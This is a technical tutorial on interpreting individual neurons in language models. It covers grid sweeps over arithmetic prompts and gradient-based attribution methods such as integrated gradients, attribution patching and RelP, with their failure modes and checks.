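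Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, from Anthropic, used the same kind of plot for learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and named the results operand plots. On this domain an operand plot is a complete description of what makes the feature fire. For 36 + 59 they found features that respond to one of the numbers, features that respond to a combination such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and features that respond to the sum. (They later suppressed these groups one at a time to test their roles.)

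The shape of the active region shows what the unit depends on. The table gives the number of cells in which a perfect detector would fire on a 100 × 100 grid, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis.

| Pattern | What the unit depends on | Example | Active cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | a only | a ends in 8 | 1,000 |
| Horizontal stripes | b only | b ends in 8 | 1,000 |
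| One diagonal falling to the right | the sum | a + b = 95 | 96 |
| Parallel diagonals falling to the right | the last digit of the sum | a + b ends in 5 | 1,000 |
| One diagonal rising to the right | the difference | a = b | 100 |
| Lattice of separate points | the last digits of both numbers | a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | 100 |
| Solid block | the rough size of both numbers | a in the 30s and b in the 50s | 100 |
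| Isolated point | one particular sum | 36 + 59 | 1 |

In real plots, bands have soft edges, some points of a lattice are brighter than others, and one unit can combine two patterns. The spacing between stripes gives the period, which you can measure more precisely with Fourier analysis than by eye.

Running the whole grid matters most for sparse patterns. A random sample of 100 sums would miss every point of the lattice in the table more than a third of the time, and a sample that included one point would give no hint of the other 99.

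Grids are also useful outside arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues plotted features against the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word. One feature fires near the end of the line however long the next word is, which gives a stripe. Another fires only when the next word is too long for the space left, so its region ends at the diagonal where the two numbers are equal. A third fires only when the word just fits. These plots use the word that comes next in the text, which may not be the one the model predicts.

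Nikankin and colleagues automated the matching of neurons to patterns. They first looked at some grids by hand and made a list of patterns, such as "the answer lies in a certain range" or "the first number leaves a certain remainder". If k prompts fit a pattern, the program takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and calculates

score = (number of prompts in both sets) / k

A neuron matches a pattern if the score reaches 0.6. For neurons thought to promote the answer directly, the program first multiplies each activation by the neuron's effect on the score of the correct answer. With this method, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator matched at least one pattern.

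That figure depends on a threshold of 0.6, which is weaker evidence for common patterns than for rare ones. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron that ignores the first number would score about 0.5 on that pattern by chance. A score of 0.6 on a pattern that fits 1% of prompts is much stronger evidence. The researchers chose 0.6 by estimating the number of wrong matches by hand. They also used a limited set of ranges, so they recorded a neuron that fires from 105 to 205 as firing from 100 to 200. The remaining 9% of the neurons still matter for the model's answers, but the researchers could not recognise a pattern in their grids.

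### Why one step can't detect a sum

A diagonal on a grid also says something about how the network computes it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a unit with an ordinary threshold cannot respond to one particular sum if it receives information about the two numbers separately. Suppose that attention has copied information about each number to the equals sign and that nothing has combined them yet. The pre-activation is then a sum of one term for each number and a constant:

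z(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + c

Take any two additions, p + q and r + s, and add their pre-activations. The terms can be regrouped:

z(p, q) + z(r, s) = f(p) + g(q) + f(r) + g(s) + 2c = z(p, s) + z(r, q)

If the unit fires on p + q and r + s, then z(p, q) and z(r, s) are both positive. Their sum equals z(p, s) + z(r, q), so at least one of these two terms must also be positive. The unit therefore also fires on p + s or r + q. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

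For example, a unit that fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot fire only when the sum is 5. A unit also cannot fire only for sums near 92, because if it fires on 90 + 2 and 2 + 90, it must also fire on 90 + 90 or 2 + 2. It can fire only when the sum is at least 100, as with f(a) = a, g(b) = b and c = −99.5. A thin diagonal on a grid is therefore a sign that some earlier unit has combined the two numbers.

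Lookup-table features do this combining in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A unit can detect "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" within the constraint by adding one point for each condition and firing only when it has both. Ten combinations of last digits, such as 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 6 and 9, give a sum that ends in 5. A later unit that adds up the ten corresponding lookup features fires whenever the sum ends in 5.

The derivation treats the attention pattern and the rescaling step as fixed, and it doesn't apply directly to the activation of a gated neuron, which is a product. The gate value and the up value each have to satisfy the constraint, but their product doesn't, as these made-up values show:

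| Sum | Gate value | Up value | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 + 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

This neuron fires on both sums that equal 5 and on neither of the others. This doesn't show that a gated neuron could pick out 5 from every possible sum, but it does make a diagonal in a Llama neuron's grid weaker evidence of an earlier combining step than it would be for a ReLU neuron. You can use the constraint again by plotting the gate and up values on separate grids.

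### How a sweep can mislead

A range that is too narrow misses part of the response. If Nikankin and colleagues had stopped at 99, neuron 6206 would have looked like a detector of numbers near 17, and neuron 7101 would have looked dead. Some curve neurons in InceptionV1's earlier layers respond weakly at the angle opposite their main one, which a sweep over half the circle could miss. The step size matters too. Testing only 0, 10, 20 and so on keeps the last digit at 0, so it can't show whether a neuron depends on that digit.

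If a sweep leaves out a variable, its plot is correct but incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that all fire between about 20 and 45 characters into the line. One fires at any line width, another mainly when lines are long, and the third mainly when the line is about to end. A sweep at a single width, like T-Tech's at 150 characters, can't distinguish these three kinds of feature. The arithmetic operator is also a variable. Nikankin and colleagues report that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it.

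Even a complete grid shows responses only to the prompts in it. For example, a sweep over prompts with a plus sign would not reveal that the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fires in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995.

A change in how the input is tokenised can look like a change in the neuron's response. Llama 3 8B represents each number up to 1,000 as one token, while GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older models, do this only up to 520. Above the limit, a number splits into two tokens, so the last token carries only part of it and every later token shifts by one position. A jump in the curve at that point may come from the split rather than the number's size. Nikankin and colleagues leave out prompts whose answer is negative or exceeds the limit, which removes almost half of the subtraction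 grid. Those cells should stay blank, because filling them with zeros would make every subtraction neuron seem to switch off when a is smaller than b.

Artificial inputs cause a different kind of error. On heatmaps of drawn curves, Cammarata and colleagues saw thin wisps where barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations, so a single drawing can give an unrepresentative value. Neuron 4a:406, one layer later, seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. After a sweep, it is worth checking real examples to see whether the variable is the one that matters in practice.

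The constant part of the prompt can also affect the result. Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different pairs of characters into the aluminium passage, where Claude 3.5 Haiku originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this probability only moderately, but a few, such as "@@" and ">>", disrupted the prediction. In files that record changes to code, "@@" marks the start of a section. An attention head that normally attends to the previous line break also attended to the inserted characters. A result that holds for only one template may therefore reflect the template rather than the input being varied.

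The easiest mistake is to sweep one variable while holding another at a value where the neuron is inactive. If a feature responds only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9, sweeping a with b fixed at 50 gives a flat line at zero, as do nine out of ten fixed values of b. The curve can also be flat when the neuron is active, as in the toy network when x₁ is fixed at 1 and x₂ varies. Recording the pre-activation helps only if the fixed value keeps the neuron below its threshold, because in the toy network the pre-activation is flat too. It is safer to repeat the sweep with several fixed values, including at least one from a prompt that already activates the neuron.

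## Crediting one activation to the inputs with gradients

Sweeps work well when a researcher has a short list of variables to test. When a prompt has hundreds of words and the researcher doesn't know which ones matter, gradients can score them all at once. The scores describe one neuron at one token position on one input.

### Three scores

Let a(x) be the neuron's activation on an input x, and xᵢ one of the numbers that make up that input. The plain gradient is

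Gᵢ = ∂a(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the value of the input:

GIᵢ = xᵢ × ∂a(x)/∂xᵢ

If the activation is just a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient times the input is exactly what each input adds to the sum, its weight times its value. For other neurons, it estimates how far the activation would fall if xᵢ went to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant as xᵢ changed. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) uses the absolute value of this estimate to rank a network's hidden units instead of removing them one at a time.

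Integrated gradients doesn't assume a constant slope. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to x and averages the slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂a(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The credits always add up to the change in activation:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = a(x) − a(x′)

This property is called completeness. It follows from calculus, because adding up slope times distance along a path gives the total change between its ends.

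In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in each token's vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these numbers per token. Researchers usually add up the credits within each vector to get one credit per token.

### Two neurons with the same credits

The toy network from the first section contains a unit h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For inputs of 0 or 1, it fires only when both are on, so we call it the AND neuron. The difference h₁ − h₂ equals min(1, x₁ + x₂), which reaches 1 as soon as either input is on, so we call it the OR neuron. Both neurons output 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

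At (1, 1) the AND neuron is above its threshold, so its slope with respect to each input is 1, and gradient times input also credits each input with 1. Setting either input to 0 lowers the activation from 1 to 0. Along the integrated gradients path, both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. The slope for each input is 0 until α reaches 0.5 and 1 after that, so its average is 0.5.

The OR neuron has levelled off at (1, 1), so its gradient is 0 and setting one input to 0 changes nothing. Along the path, its gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it again averages 0.5.

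| Measure at (1, 1) | AND neuron | OR neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Drop when one input goes to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop when both inputs go to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Here gradient times input correctly predicts the effect of removing one input, but not the effect of removing both. Removing both lowers each neuron's activation by 1, while the credits add up to 2 for the AND neuron and 0 for the OR neuron. Integrated gradients gives credits of 0.5 and 0.5 for both neurons, which add up to the correct total but don't show whether both inputs are needed or either one is enough. A neuron that computes the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 would get the same credits, although each of its inputs contributes independently of the other.

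The slopes along the path differ between the AND and OR neurons, but averaging them discards this information. Plotting the slope against α before averaging preserves it and requires no extra gradient computations. A slope that appears only late in the path suggests that the inputs must combine to pass a threshold, and one that disappears early suggests that the neuron's output has levelled off.

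The split also depends on how far each input is from its baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each half. The paper concedes that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

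It also argued that averaging gradients along paths is the only way to satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements, including completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false. The argument relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, but raising an input can easily lower a neuron's activation. The 2022 paper restored the result by adding a further requirement. The requirements therefore narrow the choice of method but still leave more than one.

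### Gated neurons behave like the AND neuron

When a gated neuron's gate value is large, its activation is roughly the product of the gate value g · x and the up value u · x. Suppose x is the sum of two parts, one from each number in a prompt. If the first part contributes only a gate value of 10 and the second only an up value of 3, the activation is about 30, and removing either part reduces it to zero.

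Gradient times input credits each part with 30, for a total of 60. Integrated gradients from zero credits each part with 15, for a total of 30. Gradient times input gives twice the total for any product of this kind, because doubling x quadruples the activation, so the slope at x is twice the average slope between zero and x. Neuron 8887 of Llama 3.1 8B comes close to this case. A credit of 15 for each number would not show that the neuron needs both.

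### Computing the integral

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂a(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k from 1 to m

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. With five steps, the AND neuron's slopes are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so each input gets a credit of 0.6. The credits add up to 1.2, but the activation changed by only 1, so five steps are too few. With 50 steps, each credit is exactly 0.5.

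*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true change, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends comparing the sum with the true change every time and adding steps if they disagree. Captum's function for a single neuron uses 50 steps and a baseline of zero by default. It can also leave out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), but the scores are then average slopes and no longer add up to the change. A matching sum shows that the arithmetic is accurate, but not that the baseline is sensible.

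*From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a network trained to reproduce the responses of cells in a salamander's retina. The network takes a film clip of 50 × 50 pixels and 40 time steps and outputs the firing rate of one cell. A film with zero contrast is a natural baseline because the researchers could assume it produces no response. The credits for all 100,000 input numbers then add up to the firing rate itself.

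They also credited the response to the 10,368 units of the network's first layer. When the film was a uniform flash, units of the same type behaved alike at every position, so there were only eight credits to compare, one per type. Real retinas fire a strong burst when a regular series of flashes skips one. Three of the eight unit types had large credits in this case, and a reduced network with only those three reproduced the burst and the way its timing shifts with the rhythm of the flashes. This is stronger evidence than the credits alone, because it tests whether those three types are enough to produce the response.

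### Choosing the baseline

Few inputs have a baseline as obvious as a blank film, and the choice of baseline can completely change the credits. The table gives the integrated gradients credits for the AND and OR neurons at (1, 1) under four baselines.

| Baseline | AND neuron | OR neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), both inputs off | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the mean input | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
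| The four on/off inputs, credits averaged | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| (0, 1), only x₁ differs | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

A **zero baseline** is simple, but it gives no credit to any input that is itself zero. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no credit, which Lundstrom and colleagues point out is a problem for a network recognising a blackbird. They describe averaging the results from a black and a white baseline as one remedy.

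For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a vector of zeros as the baseline, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disagrees for models that write text from left to right, because their training never includes a zero vector and so doesn't teach them to treat it as missing information. Its own model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so it learned to treat the mask token's vector as missing information, which makes that vector a sensible baseline. Most language models have no such token. Zero is easier to justify when a researcher credits an activation to earlier ReLU neurons instead of words, since a ReLU neuron at zero has detected nothing.

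**The mean.** With a mean baseline, the credits reflect how the input differs from a typical one. But the OR neuron already outputs 1 at the mean input (0.5, 0.5), so when it outputs 1 there is no change to divide between the inputs, even though it outputs 0 on one of the four real inputs. The mean also may not be a real input, just as the mean of many word vectors isn't a word. Averaging the credits over many real baselines avoids both problems. It also separates the AND neuron from the OR neuron in the table, because some of those baselines differ from the input in only one value.

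**A matched input.** The third option, and the most precise of the three, is a real input that differs from the original in one chosen respect. Llama 3.1 8B reads "36" as a single token, so no method that credits tokens can divide the credit between the 3 and the 6. Baselines that change one digit at a time can test each digit separately. If a neuron depends only on the last digit of the first number, "36 + 59" gets zero total credit against "46 + 59", and the total credit against "37 + 59" shows whether changing the 6 to a 7 affects the neuron's activation.

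When the input and baseline differ in only one token, the integral is unnecessary. By completeness, that token's total credit equals the difference between the two activations, which takes two forward passes to compute. Integrated gradients adds information only when several tokens differ and the researcher wants to divide the change in activation among them.

The two prompts should also contain the same number of tokens. *XU-RS* (2026) credits a measure of a language model's uncertainty to the words of a prompt. It uses 960 synthetic examples describing fictional medical conditions, in versions with and without a distinguishing test result. Adding the result can lengthen the prompt and shift all the later text to new positions, but the attribution calculation keeps the original prompt's positions. The paper therefore runs each reference prompt twice, once normally and once under the attribution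 settings. If the results differ, the credits no longer explain the difference between the two prompts as the model would normally process them.

### Do the credits depend on what the network learned?

Credits drawn over an image can look convincing even when they don't reflect the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by erasing what networks had learned and checking whether the maps changed. The tests used the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

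One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, block by block from the output down to the input (17 blocks for Inception v3). The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so a method that explains what networks learn should produce a different map for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

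| Method | Result of the tests |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed clearly, so it passed |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | Changed clearly, so it passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changed when the weights were random, so it failed |
| Guided GradCAM, a product of the two above | Barely changed when the weights were random, so it failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs of the credits were scrambled |

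Guided backpropagation is ordinary backpropagation, except that it sets negative gradients to zero whenever it passes back through a ReLU. This is a problem for the OR neuron, whose true gradient at (1, 1) is 0 because the positive path through h₁ and the negative path through h₂ cancel. Guided backpropagation deletes the negative path and assigns 1 to each input, the same as for the AND neuron. If the weight on h₂ were −3 instead of −1, the activation would fall as the inputs rise, but guided backpropagation would still assign 1 to each input.

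The mixed result for integrated gradients has a simpler cause. Like gradient times input, it multiplies by the input. In a picture of a digit on a black background, every background pixel therefore gets zero credit whatever the weights are, and the outline of the digit stays visible after the weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues found that the ranking of pixels stayed similar after randomisation if they ignored the signs of the credits, but with the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Anyone comparing credits between two networks should therefore keep the signs and measure the similarity numerically, because the pictures can look alike even when the credits differ.

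Guided backpropagation's earlier failure may be partly a product of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and produced visibly different maps for a random one, so it passed. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that one relevance-based method fails the weight test. It randomised the last three layers of another image classifier, and the method gave almost the same maps as before, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

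The test can easily be adapted to a single neuron by replacing the weights in the layers below it with random ones, recomputing the credits for the same prompts, and comparing them with the originals. The original credits are also worth comparing with those for another neuron in the same layer, since Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that some backward methods hardly distinguish one neuron from another. Passing either test doesn't show that the credits are right, but failing one shows that they contain little information about this neuron.

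### What the impossibility theorems prove

A method can depend on the network's weights and still mislead about what the neuron would do if an input changed. The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, depends on three assumptions. The method must be complete, and it must be linear, so the credits for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate credits. The network must also come from a moderately rich class of functions, any of which it could be, a condition that ordinary neural networks easily meet. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs, both satisfy the first two assumptions.

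A neuron with one input is enough to see the problem. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2, and three neurons that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- x/2, which is rising at 2
- min(1, x), which is flat at 2
- a neuron that climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1, which is falling at 2

Completeness gives the input a credit of 1 in all three cases, so the credit doesn't show whether raising the input a little would raise the activation, lower it or leave it unchanged. Any rule that uses only the credit must treat all three the same way. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right with probability p on the rising neuron and wrong with probability p on the falling one, so it does no better than a guess made without the credit.

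With many inputs, we can change the credits without changing the neuron's behaviour near the actual input. For example, we can add to the neuron a function of x₁ alone that is zero around the actual input but not at the baseline. By choosing the function's value at the baseline, we can shift the integrated gradients credit for x₁ by any amount. The credit depends on the neuron's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the input, although the question was only about its behaviour near the input.

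This theorem concerns methods that satisfy its requirements, and shows that satisfying them doesn't make a method's scores useful for predicting behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) wrongly presents it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient gives the slope at the input by definition.

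*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its key condition is that equally good models can rely on different members of a correlated pair. For example, one trained network might use the dollar sign and another the digits that follow it. The result limits claims about what networks in general rely on more than it limits claims about one neuron in one network, where a researcher can delete the dollar sign and see whether the neuron's activation changes.

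### What defenders of attribution reply

The replies accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Sarpong and Commey argue that credits are meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path, so asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. Their argument is a fair defence of integrated gradients as a way to divide a change in activation among the inputs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the neuron would do on a different input, which is usually why people study a neuron.

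Another response is to change the method. SHAP and integrated gradients can give different credits to models that behave identically near an input, so *VARSHAP* (2025) proposes scores that depend only on the model's behaviour near that input. These scores don't depend on a distant baseline, but they also don't explain the model's behaviour farther away.

The most useful reply for work on neurons concerns the third assumption. A trained neuron is one particular function, and it may be much better behaved than the worst function in its class. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the function could be, meaning that the functions that agree with the explanation form a less complex set than those that merely give the same output. Without further assumptions, even the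 plain gradient fails this test, because a function can bend sharply right next to the point where the gradient is taken.

Gradients are informative if we know that the function's slopes and curvature are small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold throughout a region around the input. A neuron in a language model doesn't automatically meet either condition, and one whose response repeats every ten numbers violates the first. But a researcher can test whether a gradient holds over a region by running the model.

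### How the methods do on language models

In recent benchmarks, the choice between gradient methods matters a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) credits a language model's output to its attention heads and MLP layers, then scores each method by how much of the model's behaviour the highest-ranked components preserve.

| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
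|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, four variants | 1.10 to 1.26 | 1.10 to 1.27 |
| Addition | 0.14 | 1.20 |
| Months | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Weekdays | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| Hours | 0.14 | 0.91 |

One backward pass did about as well as the full integral on the grammar tasks but was nearly useless on arithmetic. The benchmark doesn't isolate the cause, but parts of the network that have levelled off, like the OR neuron, would produce this kind of gap. The paper's own method, which learns which components to keep, did better than both on arithmetic, with scores from 1.26 to 1.89. These results concern components and outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about crediting a neuron's activation to words, but they are a good reason not to rely on gradient times input alone for neurons that do arithmetic.

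Different methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5.

To settle such disagreements, researchers usually remove the words with the highest credit and measure how much the output changes. As with any masking, the change may come partly from the unnatural input. *ICE* (2026) found that the faithfulness scores of attribution methods depend on how the tester removes words, across languages and for both gradients and attention weights. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations replace words instead of deleting them, which keeps the prompt length stable. Swapping in another ordinary word, such as "36" for "46", avoids most of the problem of unnatural input because the new prompt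 is as natural as the old one.

### Checking credits against real changes

The practical answer to all these doubts is to compare the scores with what the neuron actually does on a sample of inputs. For the plain gradient, the predicted effect of swapping one token for another is

predicted change = ∇a(x) · (e_new − e_old)

where ∇a(x) is the gradient for that token's vector, and e_old and e_new are the vectors of the old and new tokens. The real change is the activation on the new prompt minus the activation on the old one. The check goes as follows:

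1. Choose perhaps 200 prompts, mostly ones on which the neuron is active, plus some on which it is not.
2. Run one backward pass per prompt and store the gradients.
3. For each prompt, choose ten replacements for one word, such as ten other numbers, and compute the predicted changes. The same gradient serves for all ten.
4. Run the 2,000 altered prompts and record the real changes.
5. Plot predicted against real changes, and calculate their correlation and how often the signs agree.
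6. Repeat the comparison with the gradients of a different neuron in the same layer, to see how much agreement arises without any real connection.

If the predicted changes match the real ones well, you can use gradients to pick out the important words in longer prompts, though the top-ranked words are still worth testing directly. If the predictions are poor, it is better to go back to sweeps. If the predictions are all exactly zero but the real changes are not, the neuron was probably below its threshold, and repeating the check with the pre-activation may help.

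The sample should include swaps of two words at once. For the AND neuron at (1, 1), the gradient correctly predicts that the activation drops by 1 when one input goes to 0. When both go to 0, it predicts a drop of 2, but the real drop is 1. For the OR neuron, it correctly predicts no change when one input goes to 0, but it also predicts no change when both do, and the real drop is 1. A sample of only single swaps would miss both errors.

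For integrated gradients, we compare an input's credit with the real drop in activation when that input alone returns to its baseline value. A drop larger than the credit suggests that the neuron's response depends on having the inputs together, and a smaller drop suggests that one input can replace the other. Each input to the AND and OR neurons has a credit of 0.5, but the drop is 1 for the AND neuron and 0 for the OR neuron. For the averaging neuron (x₁ + x₂)/2, the credit and the drop are equal.

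## Tracing a neuron's input through a transformer

A neuron in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B comes after many layers of attention, rescaling and gated MLPs. Its gradient with respect to the words of the prompt passes back through all of them, and the kinds of error that gradients make on a single AND or OR neuron can accumulate along the way. Several teams have therefore changed the backward pass to treat some parts of the network as constants. They leave the forward pass alone, so the model's computation is unchanged. The resulting credits describe how the network produced the neuron's activation on that particular prompt.

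### Where the raw gradient goes wrong

Attention weights come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. When one score is far above the rest, the softmax is nearly flat. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.998, and changing a word would lower that token's score by 8 points and its weight to 0.12. The slope at the original score is about 0.0025 per point, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02, but the actual drop is 0.88.

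Normalisation causes a different error. Before each attention and MLP block, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Take a vector of two numbers, 3 and 4, and divide it by its length, 5, so that the first output is 0.6. Gradient times input credits the 3 with 0.384 and the 4 with −0.384. The total is zero, because doubling both numbers would leave the output unchanged. (Llama divides by the root mean square instead of the length, which changes the result only by a constant factor.)

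Gated neurons inflate the total credit because gradient times input doubles the sum for a product, as the last section showed. A path through ten gated MLPs has its credit multiplied by 1,024, while one that bypasses them along the residual stream is unaffected. It therefore makes little sense to compare the credit of two words whose information took different routes.

### Attribution patching and what it missed

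Researchers ran into these problems when they tried to find which parts of a model matter for an answer. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". A second prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" instead and should continue with "John". Activation patching runs the second prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the first, and measures how much the score of "Mary" rises relative to "John". Each activation tested needs its own forward pass.

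Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (activation on prompt 1 − activation on prompt 2) × gradient on prompt 2

The formula uses the gradient of the score difference with respect to the activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the formula for every activation in the model. Patching each attention head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, and Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. If we replace the score difference with a neuron's activation and the internal activation with a token's vector, we get the word-swap prediction from the last section.

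Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and found that it worked decently for small activations, such as one head's output, but badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, then looked for important components that the method scores near zero. These misses matter more than false positives, because a researcher can catch false positives by actually patching the high-scoring components, but won't check the low-scoring ones.

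Saturated attention caused many of the misses. The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly after swapping in the new query or key (the two vectors whose dot product sets an attention score), and to use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Other misses came from cancellation. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient slightly overstates the second effect, as −1.0, the estimated total is zero. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient at one layer, repeat this for each layer in turn, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −1.0 leaves an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer zero. This takes one backward pass per layer.

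### The rules of RelP

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method, introduced in 2015, distributes the output backward through the network layer by layer, using rules meant to keep the total constant. Arora and colleagues independently developed the same approach and applied it to single MLP neurons and the connections between them. The table lists their rules for a Llama model, where σ is the logistic function, which ranges from 0 to 1.

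| Part of the network | What it computes | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Sum of value vectors times attention weights | Hold the weights constant |
| RMSNorm | x divided by its root mean square | Hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU | x × σ(x) | Hold σ(x) constant |
| Gated neuron | Gate term × up value | Halve the gradient |

In PyTorch, a call to detach is enough to make a factor constant on the way back.

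With the divisor held at 5, the 3 in the normalisation example gets credit for the whole output of 0.6 and the 4 gets none, which matches how the output was computed. At a gate value of 1, SiLU outputs 0.73. Its slope there is 0.93, so gradient times input gives 0.93, which is more than the output, while the frozen multiplier of 0.73 gives the correct total.

Only products need the halving. Once the attention weights and divisors are constant, attention and normalisation are linear, so gradient times input is exact for them. A gated MLP with frozen σ still multiplies two linear functions of its input x, so for any number α:

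f(αx) = α² f(x)

For any function with this property, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ = 2 f(x)

Halving the gradient makes the credits add up to the activation f(x) after one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs many steps to approximate the same total.

For the gated neuron in the last section, halving turns the raw credits of 30 and 30 into 15 and 15, which add up to the activation. More generally, a token's credit under these rules is

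credit = (a / 2) × (its share of the gate value + its share of the up value)

Under this formula, each token gets half the credit if one supplies the whole gate value and the other the whole up value, as roughly happens in neuron 8887, but also if both contribute equally to each value. Two backward passes, one from the gate value and one from the up value, can distinguish these cases if the two sets of credits are kept separate.

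The true gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, including any change in the attention weights, while the frozen rules hold those weights fixed and divide up credit for the observed result. Even when the credits add up to the correct total, they don't show what would happen on a different prompt. At least one other relevance method failed the random-weights test, so that test is worth running on these credits too.

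### Crediting one neuron to the words of a prompt

For a single neuron, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the prompt, and pick the token position and the quantity to explain (the activation, the gate value or the up value).
2. Start a backward pass from that quantity, apply the rules above, and stop at the token vectors.
3. Multiply each number in a token's vector by its gradient and add up the products for that token.
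4. Compare the sum over all tokens with the quantity itself. A mismatch usually means that some operation escaped the rules, or that the model's layers add constants, which take a share of the total.
5. Look separately at the marker that opens every text, which often takes much of the credit.

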